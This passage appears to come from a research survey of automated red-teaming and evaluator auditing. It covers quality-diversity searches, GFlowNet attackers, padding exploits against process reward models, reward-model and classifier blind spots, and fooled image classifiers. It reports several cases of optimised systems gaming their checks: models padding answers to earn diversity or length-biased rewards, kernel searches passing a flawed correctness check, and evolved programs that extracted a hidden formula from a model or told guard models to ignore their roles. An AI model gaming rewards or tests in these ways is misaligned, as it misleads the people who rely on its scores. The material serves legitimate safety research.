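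where R(y) is the reward for the response and β is the penalty strength. The log π(x) term is an entropy bonus, which is larger for prompts that the attacker rarely writes. Each Bᵢ(x) measures how different the prompt is from earlier ones, either in wording or in the meaning captured by an embedding. Repeating a prompt lowers its novelty, so other prompts eventually pay better.

Unlike novelty search, this attacker can give up some novelty for a higher score, or the reverse. *Learning diverse attacks on large language models for robust red-teaming* (2024) found that existing methods with novelty bonuses either still produced only a narrow range of attacks or failed to produce effective ones.

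The attacker can also earn the bonus by rewording a few strategies instead of finding new ones. *PIPETTE* (2026) found this in prompt injection, where an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Attackers could satisfy diversity terms this way while their estimated coverage of unseen attacks stopped growing. The paper's method rewards coverage of new strategies, using a record of known ones that it updates as attacks succeed.

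### Sampling in proportion to reward

*Learning diverse attacks* replaced reward maximisation with a generative flow network (GFlowNet). This is a model that learns to produce each output with a probability proportional to its reward:

π(x) = R(x) / Z,

where R(x) is now the reward for prompt x and Z is the sum of the rewards of all possible outputs. If three prompts had rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 and all others had none, a GFlowNet would write them 45%, 40% and 15% of the time. An attacker that only maximised reward would always write the first.

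Nobody can add up the rewards of all possible texts, so training has to estimate Z. Kwon, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Stable-GFlowNet*, avoid the estimate by comparing prompts in pairs, because Z then cancels out:

π(x₁) / π(x₂) = R(x₁) / R(x₂).

They report that this makes training more stable. GFlowNet attackers can still get stuck writing gibberish, or collapse when the judge's scores are noisy, so Kwon and colleagues also favour fluent text and mask unreliable rewards.

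Even a perfect GFlowNet would not sample flaws evenly, because it samples individual prompts in proportion to their rewards, so flaws that few prompts can trigger stay rare. If 1,000 prompts trigger one flaw and ten trigger another, all with equal rewards, the second flaw makes up about 1% of the samples.

### Several attackers with a shared archive

Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming (QDRT), the method of Wang and colleagues, addresses this by naming the kind of attack it wants. It uses a grid of risk categories and attack styles much like Rainbow Teaming's. Each training step picks a cell, tells the attacker to write a prompt for it, and pays the average of

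p(c | x, y) · p(s | x) · r(x, y).

The reward is the product of the judges' probabilities that the attack belongs to risk category c, that it uses style s and that the response is unsafe. If these are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8, the reward is 0.36. Because the probabilities are multiplied, a successful attack in the wrong style gets a low reward.

QDRT trains several attackers and divides the styles among them. It periodically reassigns each style, favouring attackers that already produce it often. The archive serves as a data buffer, with room for several prompts per cell. About half the training steps use new prompts and the rest reuse stored ones, so kinds of attack that the attackers seldom write stay in the training data.

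The table shows each method's QD-score, with coverage in brackets. The reinforcement learning methods used equal numbers of evaluations and training steps, and the results come from three runs.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 52.2 (60%) | 51.9 (69%) | 80.0 (73%) |
| Supervised training with named cells | 64.0 (75%) | 66.3 (83%) | 101.1 (82%) |
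| Reinforcement learning for success alone | 64.4 (58%) | 68.9 (60%) | 80.3 (66%) |
| GFlowNet | 89.0 (81%) | 73.4 (75%) | 97.3 (79%) |
| QDRT | 101.3 (97%) | 95.2 (99%) | 129.6 (97%) |

Training the model in the first row with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success lowered its coverage on all three targets. Naming the cells in the instruction raised coverage by 9 to 15 percentage points without any reinforcement learning, so part of QDRT's lead probably comes from the instruction.

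Dividing QD-score by coverage shows how strong the attacks were in the cells each method filled. By this measure, QDRT's attacks were slightly weaker than the GFlowNet's on Llama and Gemma and about 8% stronger on Qwen. QDRT's higher QD-score on Llama and Gemma therefore comes from filling more cells. The comparison also favours QDRT because it trained on the grid used to measure the results, while the GFlowNet had no information about it. Coverage here is visitation coverage, so a filled cell need not contain a successful attack.

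### A lower failure rate from a broader audit

Jain, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL*, tested what happens when an attacker loses its diversity rewards. They trained a questioner to ask about 1,000 photographs so that a fixed vision-language model, which answers questions about images, would get the answers wrong. A third model checked the questions and answers. The reward was

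a · (d_sem + d_lex) · V · (1 − C) − b · (1 − V),

where V is 1 for a valid question and 0 otherwise, C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and a and b are weights. The semantic term d_sem is the embedding distance to the most similar earlier question about the same image that the model got wrong. The lexical term d_lex is 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of stored questions that begin with the same two words. If nine stored questions begin with "How many", the lexical term for another is only 0.1.

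The next table gives the results, as judged by a model that was not used in the training. The failure rate is the share of valid questions that the vision-language model answered wrongly.

| Diversity terms in the reward | Valid questions | Failure rate | Semantic diversity | Lexical diversity | Skills tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 89.67% | 66.70% | 59.29 | 0.16 | 108 |
| Semantic only | 87.18% | 56.54% | 68.48 | 0.19 | 118 |
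| Semantic and lexical | 83.44% | 47.58% | 64.96 | 0.53 | 126 |
| Both, without the penalty for invalid questions | 75.82% | 47.47% | 63.25 | 0.56 | 123 |

The 66.70% failure rate came from a few repeated question forms. It counts every repetition as another failure, even though the hundredth miscounted object adds little information beyond the first ten. Before any training, the questioner had a failure rate of 32.20% and tested 109 skills, so training for success alone roughly doubled the failure rate without testing any more skills. Training with both diversity terms raised the failure rate less, to 47.58%, but increased the number of skills tested to 126. Those results are more useful to someone who has to repair the model, though a tester who wants many examples of one known weakness might prefer the higher failure rate.

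The evidence for greater breadth has limits. A skill counts if more than 20 questions test it, whether or not the model fails them. Lexical diversity is the entropy of the questions' first two words, which the questioner is rewarded for varying, so its rise to 0.53 is unsurprising. When Jain and colleagues based the lexical reward on the first three words, semantic diversity rose to 82.71 but the number of skills fell to 109. The trained questioners also missed six skills that simpler methods tested, although the model failed questions on those skills less often, at an average rate of 27.6%.

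### How models exploit diversity rewards

When Jain and colleagues based the lexical reward on the first word alone, the questioner changed only that word in its templates. The failure rate was 63.98%, and lexical diversity returned to 0.16.

*Post-Training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate exploit in models trained to solve school mathematics problems. One part of the reward was for a correct final answer, and another was for differences among several responses to the same problem. The model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made the responses look more diverse. After correctly counting a girl's coins, for example, it started on an unrelated problem about powers of five.

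Chen and colleagues tried multiplying the diversity reward by the similarity between the problem and the response, but the model then added text only superficially related to the problem. For example, after a problem about a man's lunch breaks, it invented another about him walking his dog. The model stopped adding such text when the researchers replaced the correctness check with a reward model that scored the whole response. For an auditor, however, the reward model is another evaluator with its own flaws.

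The diversity formula also affects what a model can exploit. In a test where models recommended a city to visit, training on the reward alone produced Tokyo in 97 of 100 responses. When Chen and colleagues rewarded the average distance between responses, two cities made up 85 of the 100, because two groups that are far apart already have a high average distance. They prefer to measure diversity with the determinant of the matrix of similarities between responses. For two responses with cosine similarity c, the determinant equals 1 − c². It falls to zero if any two responses in a group have the same embedding. Training with a version of this measure produced 11 cities, though one still accounted for 45 responses.

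### Paying for diversity only above a threshold

The usual countermeasure is to withhold the diversity reward from poor outputs. In *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared several rules for giving this reward on mathematics problems. When they gave it to all answers, or only to wrong ones, the responses became extremely long and accuracy fell. A length penalty stopped the growth in length but did not restore accuracy. Giving the reward only to correct answers worked best.

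This rule would not have stopped the padding that Chen and colleagues saw, because those responses contained correct answers. Jain and colleagues' reward also counts diversity only when an attack succeeds, and their questioner still exploited the one-word version. A threshold stops a model from trading quality for diversity, but the model can still produce trivial variations on successful outputs.

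Many tasks have no exact answer, so the threshold has to come from a quality score. *Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) sets it separately for each prompt by scoring five responses from the starting model:

threshold = minimum + α · (maximum − mean).

With scores of 2, 4, 5, 5 and 9 and α = 0.5, the threshold is 2 + 0.5 · (9 − 5) = 4. A response that scores at least 4 earns a bonus for its distance from the nearest other response in its group. Adding quality and diversity worked less well. A small diversity weight had little effect, and larger ones reduced accuracy when the model's answers were varied.

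Even with the threshold, training needed separate penalties for excessive length, switching languages and formatting faults. The quality score came from a reward model that scores wordy answers higher, and one of the trained models exploited this by adding needless introductions. Removing these introductions raised that model's score on a separate benchmark from 2.739 to 3.302.

A threshold can also discard stepping stones. An unusual prompt that almost works earns no diversity reward, whereas MAP-Elites might keep it.

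### When to train an attacker

Training takes many queries before the attacker is useful. After that, each new prompt takes one run of the attacker, plus one query to the target and one to the judge if the tester wants to check it. Wang and colleagues used GPT-2, a very small model, for their attackers, while Rainbow Teaming used a far larger model for every rewrite. Training therefore makes most sense for a tester who needs thousands of new prompts. For a single list of a few hundred, an archive search avoids the training and needs no access to a model's weights. Wang and colleagues compared QDRT only with other trained attackers, so their results don't show whether training or archive search finds more flaws with the same number of queries.

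A trained attacker is also easier to reuse than an archive of prompts after developers repair the target model, because it can write new prompts or train further against the repaired model. Training a model to refuse every prompt in an archive can leave the underlying weakness in place. *Learning diverse attacks* reports that its attacks transferred well to other target models, and that safety training on them also made models more resistant to other trained attackers.

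An archive is easier to read than a trained attacker, because each entry already has a category. A tester can't tell what an attacker has learned from its weights, and has to sample its prompts and sort them. Jain and colleagues needed several language-model steps and a clustering program to turn their questions into a list of skills. QDRT avoids much of this work because its data buffer is already an archive. A tester can read the buffer to decide what to repair, then run the attackers again to check whether the repair worked.

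## Aiming the archive at the evaluator itself

Most searches described so far looked for prompts that make a target model misbehave, and used an evaluator to detect success. Shihab and Afrin used MAP-Elites to search for flaws in the evaluator itself. They audited process reward models (PRMs) on mathematics problems, where a program can confirm each flaw by comparing answers.

### How the audit worked

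The audit started from correct solutions to school mathematics problems in the GSM8K dataset. Shihab and Afrin sampled 120 solutions with at least two steps and attacked the 107 whose final answers matched the recorded ones. Their main target was Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, an open model that gives each step a probability of being correct. They ran the search once with the average of the step scores as the solution's score and once with the minimum.

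Each solution had its own 45-evaluation search over the grid of five edit types and five edit sizes. The search started with one edited version for each type, then ran the usual MAP-Elites loop 40 times with exploit gain as the score. Each mutation changed a stored edit's type or moved its size by one level, and the program applied the new edit to the original solution. An elite therefore passed on only its edit type and size, not its wording. This meant the search was mostly choosing which of the 25 cells to try next, which helps explain why trying every cell in turn did at least as well.

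Shihab and Afrin based their edit types on an earlier stress test of PRMs, which had already used added steps and expressions of confidence. The audit could measure how severe the weaknesses to such edits were, but it was unlikely to find an entirely unexpected kind of weakness.

### Many exploits under the average, one under the minimum

With averaged scores, the search found 44 exploits, meaning edits that made the answer wrong but raised its score. The scores rose by 0.087 on average and by 0.294 at most, on a scale from 0 to 1. With the minimum score, the search found one exploit on the same budget.

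The 44 exploits make up less than 1% of the 4,815 edits evaluated, but several came from the same problem, so the share of problems with an exploit is a better measure of how common the flaw is. About 16.8% of the problems had at least one exploit, with a 95% interval from 10.3% to 24.3%. This share falls as the score increase required to count as an exploit grows.

| Required rise in the average score | Problems with an exploit |
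|---|---|
| any rise | 16.8% (18 of 107) |
| more than 0.01 | 15.0% (16) |
| more than 0.02 | 14.0% (15) |
| more than 0.05 | 8.4% (9) |
| more than 0.1 | 3.7% (4) |
| more than 0.2 | 2.8% (3) |

The average score cannot exceed 1, so the solution whose score rose by 0.294 must have started at 0.706 or lower, even though its answer was correct. The largest rises are possible only when the PRM has underrated a correct solution.

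The exploits occupied ten of the 25 cells. Each edit type has five cells, so at least two types worked. They may still exploit the same flaw, because repeating the wrong answer or adding a confident conclusion also lengthens the solution.

### Why padding raises an average

A PRM of this kind scores each step from the question and the steps so far, so text added at the end leaves the earlier scores unchanged. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and an edit appends m steps with an average score of u. The scores now add up to kr + mu, and the average changes by

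(kr + mu)/(k + m) − r = m(u − r)/(k + m).

If a solution has five steps that average 0.7, appending five that average 0.9 raises the overall average by 5 × (0.9 − 0.7)/(5 + 5) = 0.1, from 0.7 to 0.8. Appending fifteen such steps would raise it by 0.15, and appending more could never raise it by more than 0.2. Short solutions are easier to inflate. With two original steps instead of five, the same five appended steps would raise the average by about 0.14.

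An exploit also has to make the answer wrong, which may reduce the score of the last original step. If that score falls by d, the total change becomes

(m(u − r) − d)/(k + m).

With d = 0.4, the rise in the example shrinks from 0.1 to 0.06, and the score rises only if at least three steps are appended. If the original steps already average 0.95 and the padding scores 0.9, no amount of padding raises the score. This may be why the search found nothing on 89 of the 107 problems.

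Appending steps can lower the minimum step score but can't raise it. If the lowest score is 0.5, it stays at 0.5 even when every new step scores 0.9. But rewriting the lowest-scoring step can raise the minimum, which is probably how the single exploit arose. The minimum also gives no protection when the PRM gives every wrong step a high score.

If the step scores are multiplied, appending steps can't raise the overall score, because each new factor is at most 1. Using only the last step's score is much worse, because one appended step determines the whole score.

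The weakness therefore comes from the PRM and the averaging rule together. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) use this Qwen model's minimum score because, they note, it was trained to locate the first error in a solution. A model trained for that purpose may not have learned to give low scores to fluent steps after the error, but averaging still includes those steps.

Tiwari and colleagues also made solutions wordier or terser without changing their logic, and the score usually moved by less than 0.1. They suggest that these PRMs have largely overcome the length bias of outcome reward models. This is consistent with the padding result, because for the Qwen model they measured only the minimum step score, which appended steps cannot raise.

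### The control that identified padding

The formula requires only that the added steps score well, so the padding doesn't have to be deceptive. This fits the control run described earlier, in which the only edits that raised the score were those that added filler or restated what the problem asked for. Every edit in that run also added 2 to the last number in the solution, so all of them had the same kind of wrong answer and differed mainly in whether they added padding. Corrupted reasoning might still fool a PRM, since the control tested only three simple corruptions, none of them chosen with a model's help.

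### Harder problems and a second model

Shihab and Afrin repeated the audit on MATH-500, a set of harder problems, and on a second PRM, a Llama-based model from the RLHFlow project.

| | Qwen, GSM8K | Qwen, MATH-500 | RLHFlow, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions attacked | 107 | 82 | 107 |
| Exploits with the average | 44 | 41 | 645 |
| Largest rise in the average | 0.294 | 0.232 | 0.005 |
| Exploits with the minimum | 1 | 19 | 675 |
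| Cells with an exploit (average) | 10 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 25 of 25 |

The flaw was at least as common on the harder problems, where 23.2% had an exploit under averaging. The minimum was also less effective there. It allowed 19 exploits, though the largest raised the score by only 0.020. The minimum roughly halved the number of exploits on MATH-500 if any rise counts as a flaw, and eliminated them if only a rise of 0.05 or more counts.

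The search found far more exploits in the RLHFlow model than in the Qwen model, but they were all small. With the average, it found 645 exploits in the RLHFlow model and filled every cell. None raised the score by more than 0.005, so requiring a rise of 0.01 would exclude them all. If almost any edit slightly changes a model's score, a search will find many exploits by the strictest definition, but few or none that matter in practice.

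Shihab and Afrin also scored each model's exploits with the other model. All the Qwen exploits raised the RLHFlow score too, and 93% of the RLHFlow exploits raised the Qwen score. The first result is weak evidence of a shared flaw, because so many edits raise the RLHFlow score slightly. The second is hard to reconcile with the search aimed directly at the Qwen model. That search was the same size and found 44 exploits, but 93% of the 645 RLHFlow exploits would be about 600. The 93% may refer to a smaller selection, such as the elites.

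### The failed run that looked like robustness

A third audit, of a Skywork PRM, was the failed run mentioned earlier, in which the program could not read the model's scores and recorded only zeros. The exploits from the other two models also appeared to have no effect on Skywork. This seemed to be independent support for the failed run, but the same fault had produced both results.

Tiwari and colleagues tested Skywork process reward models by appending 100 tokens to flawed solutions. They found the tokens using the model's gradients, which show how each small change would affect the score. The tokens raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score from 0.24 to 0.95. On problems not used in the search, the same tokens raised the score from 0.31 to 0.92. The 7-billion-parameter model was much more resistant, with its score rising from 0.29 to at most 0.35.

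These attacks show that all-zero results would have been badly misleading for the smaller model. But they need access to the model's weights and produce unnatural text, so we can't infer from them how many exploits a working MAP-Elites audit would have found. Tiwari and colleagues score Skywork solutions by their last step, which makes appended text especially effective.

Shihab and Afrin's gradient search failed to raise the Qwen PRM's minimum step score, which instead fell from 0.66 to 0.44. But when they trained a small language model with the Qwen PRM's score as its only reward, the model found a different weakness. It learned to avoid errors by writing very little of substance. Across the PRMs they tested, models trained this way could earn rewards above 0.9 while solving fewer than 4% of the problems. These were difficult competition problems, so a small model would have solved few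 of them in any case, but the high rewards were still undeserved. Scoring by the minimum prevents a model from raising its reward by padding its solution, but not by writing less. The five edit types in Shihab and Afrin's main audit would not have explored this weakness, because none of them removes steps.

### Searching for joint failures of a model and its reward model

No published quality-diversity search seems to have deliberately targeted an outcome reward model or a moderation classifier. The direct evidence is therefore essentially one audit of PRMs, which used 189 solutions and one hand-designed grid. Evidence about other evaluators comes from different kinds of search and from fixed tests.

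In *ARES* (2026), Liang, Ma and colleagues searched for cases in which a target model gives a harmful response and its reward model approves it. They point out that red-teaming methods such as Ferret treat the reward model as a perfect evaluator. If the reward model makes mistakes, safety training can reinforce the behaviour it is supposed to remove.

A language model called the Safety Mentor builds each attack from four parts: a harmful topic, a task, a persona for the user and a tactic for making the request look legitimate. It writes the prompt together with a harmful response and a safe one. In one test, the target model answers the prompt and a judge model rates the answer from 0 (safe) to 5. In a second test, the reward model scores the two prepared responses. This can expose a flaw in the reward model even when the target model would never have written the harmful response.

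The results fall into three groups.

| Failure | Target model's answer | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model only | safe | gives the prepared harmful response a high score |
| Target model only | harmful | gives harm a low score |
| Joint | harmful | gives harm a high score |

The search chooses parts at random for the first 500 rounds. After that, it favours those that have worked before. When an attack succeeds, the weight w of each part that contributed to it becomes

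min(w · (1 + 0.2 · j/5 + 0.2 · min(s/40, 1)), 0.15),

where j is the judge's harm rating and s is the reward model's score. For a part with a weight of 0.05, a harm rating of 4 and a reward of 10 give 0.05 × (1 + 0.16 + 0.05), or about 0.06. The method also raises the weight of the broader category the part belongs to, on the assumption that related parts are likely to work too, and then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

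The cap of 0.15 and the boost for whole categories keep the search from settling on a few parts. Liang and colleagues found that stronger reinforcement made this more likely. But the search has no cells in which a weak but unusual attack could survive, so it is not a quality-diversity search. Its 6 topic, 8 task, 10 persona and 12 tactic categories give 5,760 combinations, and nothing makes it return to those that have failed.

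Liang and colleagues report that 63.5% of attempts exposed a failure, so collecting their 4,000 failures took about 6,300 attempts. This rate combines all three groups, so it doesn't show how often the reward model was wrong. Three security researchers checked the judge on 100 responses and agreed with all its "safe" labels and 96% of its "unsafe" ones. This agreement supports the harm ratings but doesn't measure how broad the reward model's flaws are.

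### Other searches for reward-model flaws

Adversarial training makes the search part of training the reward model. According to Liang and colleagues, AdvRM (Bukharin and colleagues, 2025) uses reinforcement learning to write responses unlike those the reward model was trained on, then trains the reward model to withstand them. Shihab and Afrin mention a related method for PRMs by Juneja and colleagues (2025), in which a generator trains alongside the PRM and supplies increasingly difficult wrong steps. Neither description includes an archive.

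Such an attacker needs a way to tell a flaw from a response that deserves its score. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trains one model to exploit the reward model and another to detect the exploits from the reward model's internal activations. To label the training examples, it looks for responses that score higher than the preferred answer but differ from it in a direction that doesn't match the reward model's usual pattern of preference. The labels therefore come from the reward model being tested, so a flaw that follows its usual pattern could go unnoticed.

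*RubricArmor* (2026) uses a more independent check. Its evaluator grades responses against a rubric (a list of criteria). An attack succeeds only if the response meets every criterion and a separate judge model confirms that it has a defect that substantially lowers its quality. This resembles Shihab and Afrin's exploit gain, with a judge model in place of the exact-answer check. The attacker also uses a record of earlier attempts, which might help it avoid repetition, but unlike an archive, the record does not reserve places for different kinds of defect.

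Dharna and colleagues recount an extreme case of an attacker settling on a single flaw. A team at OpenAI accidentally over-optimised a language model against a reward model for positive sentiment, and the language model learned to turn stories into descriptions of wedding parties, no matter how the stories began.

Fixed tests suggest that there are more flaws to find. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight outcome reward models on pairs of responses, one good and one altered to exploit a known bias. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of pairs on average, but every model did poorly in at least one category. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model chose the good response only 21% of the time. An overall average hides such weaknesses, which is a reason to keep results by category, as an archive does. The test can only cover biases that its designers already knew.

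*RewardExplainer* (2026) takes a step toward finding unknown biases. From 50 pairs of responses scored by one reward model, it identified six possible biases, including redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and uncertainty expressed in numbers. A tester could use such a list to choose the features of a grid, then search for the most severe example of each bias.

### Safety classifiers

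Research on safety classifiers has mostly focused on missed harms, where unsafe content passes as safe. *DARWIN* (2026), for example, evolves attackers and a safety classifier together, and counts an attack only if the prompt keeps its harmful intent and the classifier labels it safe. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (2026) notes this focus in earlier work and studies false alarms instead, using attacks that make text and image classifiers reject harmless requests.

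Recent quality-diversity studies still use the classifier or judge to score attacks on another model. *EvoFlint* (2026) used a single GPT-4o judge to build an archive of 39 multi-turn attack strategies, and had not tested how much the results depend on that choice. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* detected refusals by looking for set phrases. From a manual reading of 50 responses, the paper estimates that this method misclassified about 12%, mainly by treating ambiguous answers as refusals. Both studies' results could therefore mix evaluator flaws with the target model's failures.

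Munshi and colleagues came closer to exposing a classifier's weaknesses when they replaced their ten-category harm score with an ordinary toxicity classifier. They report that the classifier reliably detected overt harms such as hate speech, but struggled with misinformation, privacy violations and cybersecurity exploits written in a neutral or technical tone. They found this incidentally while testing their own method, and did not build an archive of the classifier's errors.

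A deliberate audit of missed harms could follow the design of the PRM audit. It would start with texts that people have confirmed are harmful, edit them, and measure

gain = max(0, p(x) − p(x′)) if both x and x′ are harmful, and 0 otherwise,

where p is the classifier's probability of "unsafe", x is the original text and x′ the edited one. The features could be the kind of harm and the kind of edit.

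The condition that x′ is still harmful is hard to check. A program could check all 4,815 edited mathematics answers with very little compute, but a person may have to read an edited text to decide whether it could still do harm. The tester could reduce this work by asking for a human label only when an edit lowers the classifier's score enough to enter the archive, since every other edit would be discarded anyway.

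## Flaws exposed in image classifiers and scoring programs

Researchers applied MAP-Elites to an evaluator well before they applied it to language models. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) evolved images that look meaningless to people but that an image classifier labels with near certainty. They were surprised by the flaw because they had hoped the search would produce recognisable pictures.

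### One image per class

Nguyen and colleagues tested AlexNet, a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs in 1,000 classes, and LeNet, trained on MNIST's handwritten digits. Their archive had one cell per class, and an image's score in a cell was the network's confidence that the image belonged to that class. The search followed the usual MAP-Elites loop, except that each new image competed in every cell instead of only one.

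The experiments represented images in two ways. Pixel images started as random noise, and mutation changed individual pixel values. Pattern images came from a small network that calculates each pixel's colour from its position, which tends to produce symmetry and repetition. Picbreeder, the website where visitors found the skull, uses the same kind of network.

| Classifier | Images | Generations | Median confidence |
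|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet (digits) | pixel | 200 | 99.99% |
| LeNet (digits) | pattern | 200 | 99.99% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | pixel | 20,000 | 21.59% |
| AlexNet (photographs) | pattern | 5,000 | 88.11% |

For comparison, AlexNet's median confidence was 86.7% on real photographs it labelled correctly. The pixel images did much worse on AlexNet but still reached at least 99% confidence in 45 classes.

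Nguyen and colleagues judged whether the images were recognisable themselves, and report no test with other viewers. Some of the pattern images, including those for bagel and strawberry, resemble their class, so not every high score is a mistake.

### What the variety revealed

The images in the 1,000 cells varied widely, although the search could have filled every cell with nearly identical ones, since earlier work had shown that a change too small for people to see can switch a network's label. The images often contained a distinctive feature of the class, such as orange on blue for a starfish or red stitching on white for a baseball. When Nguyen and colleagues removed copies of a repeated element, the network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that the network tends to respond to local features rather than to how an object fits together. Similar results across many classes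 are stronger evidence for this than a single fooling image would have been, and they suggest a common cause.

Within a run, closely related classes often had similar images. For example, three kinds of lizard shared one type of image in one run and a different type in another. Several types of image can therefore fool the network about the same class. An archive with one elite per class keeps only one of them, but repeating the search revealed others.

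Confidence was lowest for dogs and cats, which make up an unusually large share of the classes. The network may be harder to fool on these classes because it was trained on more pictures of these animals. But its confidences also have to add up to 100%, so an image that resembles several breeds can't score highly for any one of them. Nguyen and colleagues did not separate these explanations, so a low score in a cell may reflect how the score is calculated rather than a more reliable evaluator.

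They also tested whether the images fooled other networks. A second ImageNet network with the same design, trained from a different random start, gave 64.4% of the images the same label. AlexNet and GoogLeNet, whose designs differ from the first network's, did so for 17% to 21%. A second classifier with a different design would therefore have labeled most of the images differently. But this protection weakened when the search targeted the average confidence of three networks, two of them closely related. After 4,000 generations, the search had found images with at least 90% average confidence for 231 classes.

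### Retraining on the fooling images

Nguyen and colleagues then trained new networks with an extra class for fooling images. For ImageNet, they added 9,000 pattern images to this class, about seven times as many as in an ordinary class. When they ran the search against the new network, the median confidence fell from 88.1% to 11.7%. The error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%.

The new network had partly learned to recognise the style of the pattern images. It put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures from Picbreeder in the new class, although it had never seen pictures like them. That explains why it was harder to fool with new pattern images, but someone who wanted the Picbreeder pictures identified would count those 45 labels as errors. The retraining experiments also used only pattern images, so the lower confidence doesn't show that the network was any harder to fool with pixel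 images.

Retraining did not help with handwritten digits. Nguyen and colleagues repeated it until they had a fifteenth network, and by then fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. The search still found images that fooled this network with a median confidence of 99.15%. Median confidence had dropped to 72.5% for the fourth network and 76.1% for the seventh, but it recovered in the next round each time. A tester who stopped after either round might have thought the retraining was working. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that pattern images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from simple digits.

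### Errors in a benchmark for fast programs

Searches meant to solve a problem also run into evaluator flaws. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018) selected 32 accounts of surprising results for *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, from 90 submissions by researchers who evolve programs, robots and simulated organisms. Two of their four categories concern evaluators: scores that failed to capture what the experimenter wanted, and software or hardware bugs that evolution exploited. They note that researchers usually fix such problems without publishing them. The published cases therefore don't show how often these problems occur.

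Several recent cases involve KernelBench, a set of 250 tasks that each ask for a fast kernel, a program that runs on a graphics processor. The scoring program checks that the kernel's output matches that of a reference program, then compares their running times.

In February 2025, Sakana AI presented the AI CUDA Engineer, in which language models rewrote kernels and reused earlier ones from an archive. The company claimed that the resulting kernels ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the standard versions. The Import AI newsletter *Cheating reasoning models; better CUDA kernels via AI; life models* (2025) reports that an outside user examined some of the kernels and found that they had cheated the evaluation. The news article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's admission that the search had found a memory exploit that sometimes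 avoided the correctness check.

*Kevin* describes an error of this kind in KernelBench, possibly the same one. The scoring program ran the reference first, so the tested kernel could receive memory that still held the reference's output. A kernel that calculated only part of the answer would pass, because the rest was already there. The developers fixed this by running the tested kernel before the reference.

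*EvoEngineer* (2025) re-tested the kernels that Sakana AI had released. Their median speed fell from 1.13 to 0.82 times that of the standard version, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The original scoring scripts were not public, so other differences in measurement may account for part of the drop. When the search was run again with the error fixed, the median was 1.10, so the search could find real improvements, but much smaller ones than the headline claim.

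Sakana AI's follow-up paper, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025), reports problems in the tasks themselves. Some reference programs were needlessly slow. Some correct outputs were so small that rounding errors could hide a wrong answer, and others barely changed when the inputs did. On 200 tasks, a new version of the search achieved an average speedup of 3.13 times, which fell to 1.49 once Lange and colleagues excluded the flawed tasks. Some of the false speedups were between 50 and 120 times. A single false speedup of 100 times adds about 0.5 to the mean of 200 tasks, so a few bad tasks can produce most of an apparent gain. The paper's new benchmark tests each kernel with several starting states and input settings, and measures its speed in more than one way.

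### Errors in AlphaEvolve's scoring programs

AlphaEvolve is a Google DeepMind system in which a language model alters programs and a scoring program determines which ones to build on. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues, 2025) describes its use on 67 mathematical problems and reports several scoring errors.

Their first problem was to find a function that maximizes a certain ratio of integrals. The scoring program estimated the integrals numerically, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function. It always ended up with highly irregular functions that exploited the estimates and received impossibly high scores. For example, if a program estimated an integral from 100 points, a function with a narrow spike at each point would get a large estimate even if its true integral were close to zero.

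These errors were easy to recognise, because an existing proof shows that the ratio cannot exceed 0.411. Georgiev and colleagues say that if they tried again, they would allow only step functions with steps of fixed width, as they did for similar problems. A program can calculate the integrals of such functions exactly.

Another problem was to find the largest object that can pass through a bent corridor. The check was deliberately cautious, counting only the parts of the object that provably stayed inside the corridor. Approximation could therefore make an object look smaller than it was, but not larger.

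Georgiev and colleagues also let the evolved programs question language models. In a guessing game, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function and could pay to ask a model that had been given the function. Each program faced about 100 functions, so the researchers used a very cheap model. They instructed it not to reveal the function, but the search found prompts that sometimes made it repeat the formula. The best programs then competed on how quickly they could extract the formula. The researchers limited the model to "yes" or "no" and counted any other reply as "yes". This stopped the leak, but the model's answers were often wrong.

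The scoring of a logic puzzle at first had the opposite fault and underrated a correct solution. The program had to question three guards, played by cheap language models, to find the door with the largest prize. AlphaEvolve soon found a strategy that should have won $110 every time, but it earned only $83 on average because the guards misunderstood the questions. The search first made the questions clearer, then added instructions for the guards to ignore their assigned roles, and eventually earned the full $110. Comments in the evolved code described the guards as the bottleneck and proposed attacking the simulation, which made the change of approach easy to see. The score alone would not have revealed the manipulation, because it matched what the original strategy should have earned.

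### Whether the archive was needed

The archive was not necessary for producing the fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues say that evolving images for one class at a time gave the same results, although they don't show the data. They also used the network's gradient, without an archive, to produce images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. They chose MAP-Elites because one run could cover all 1,000 classes, which took less computation.

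Switching the image representation from pixels to patterns raised AlexNet's median confidence in the fooling images from 21.59% to 88.11%, with a quarter as many generations. Gradient ascent produced another type of fooling image. A tester may therefore find a wider range of flaws by changing how the search makes candidates than by enlarging the archive.

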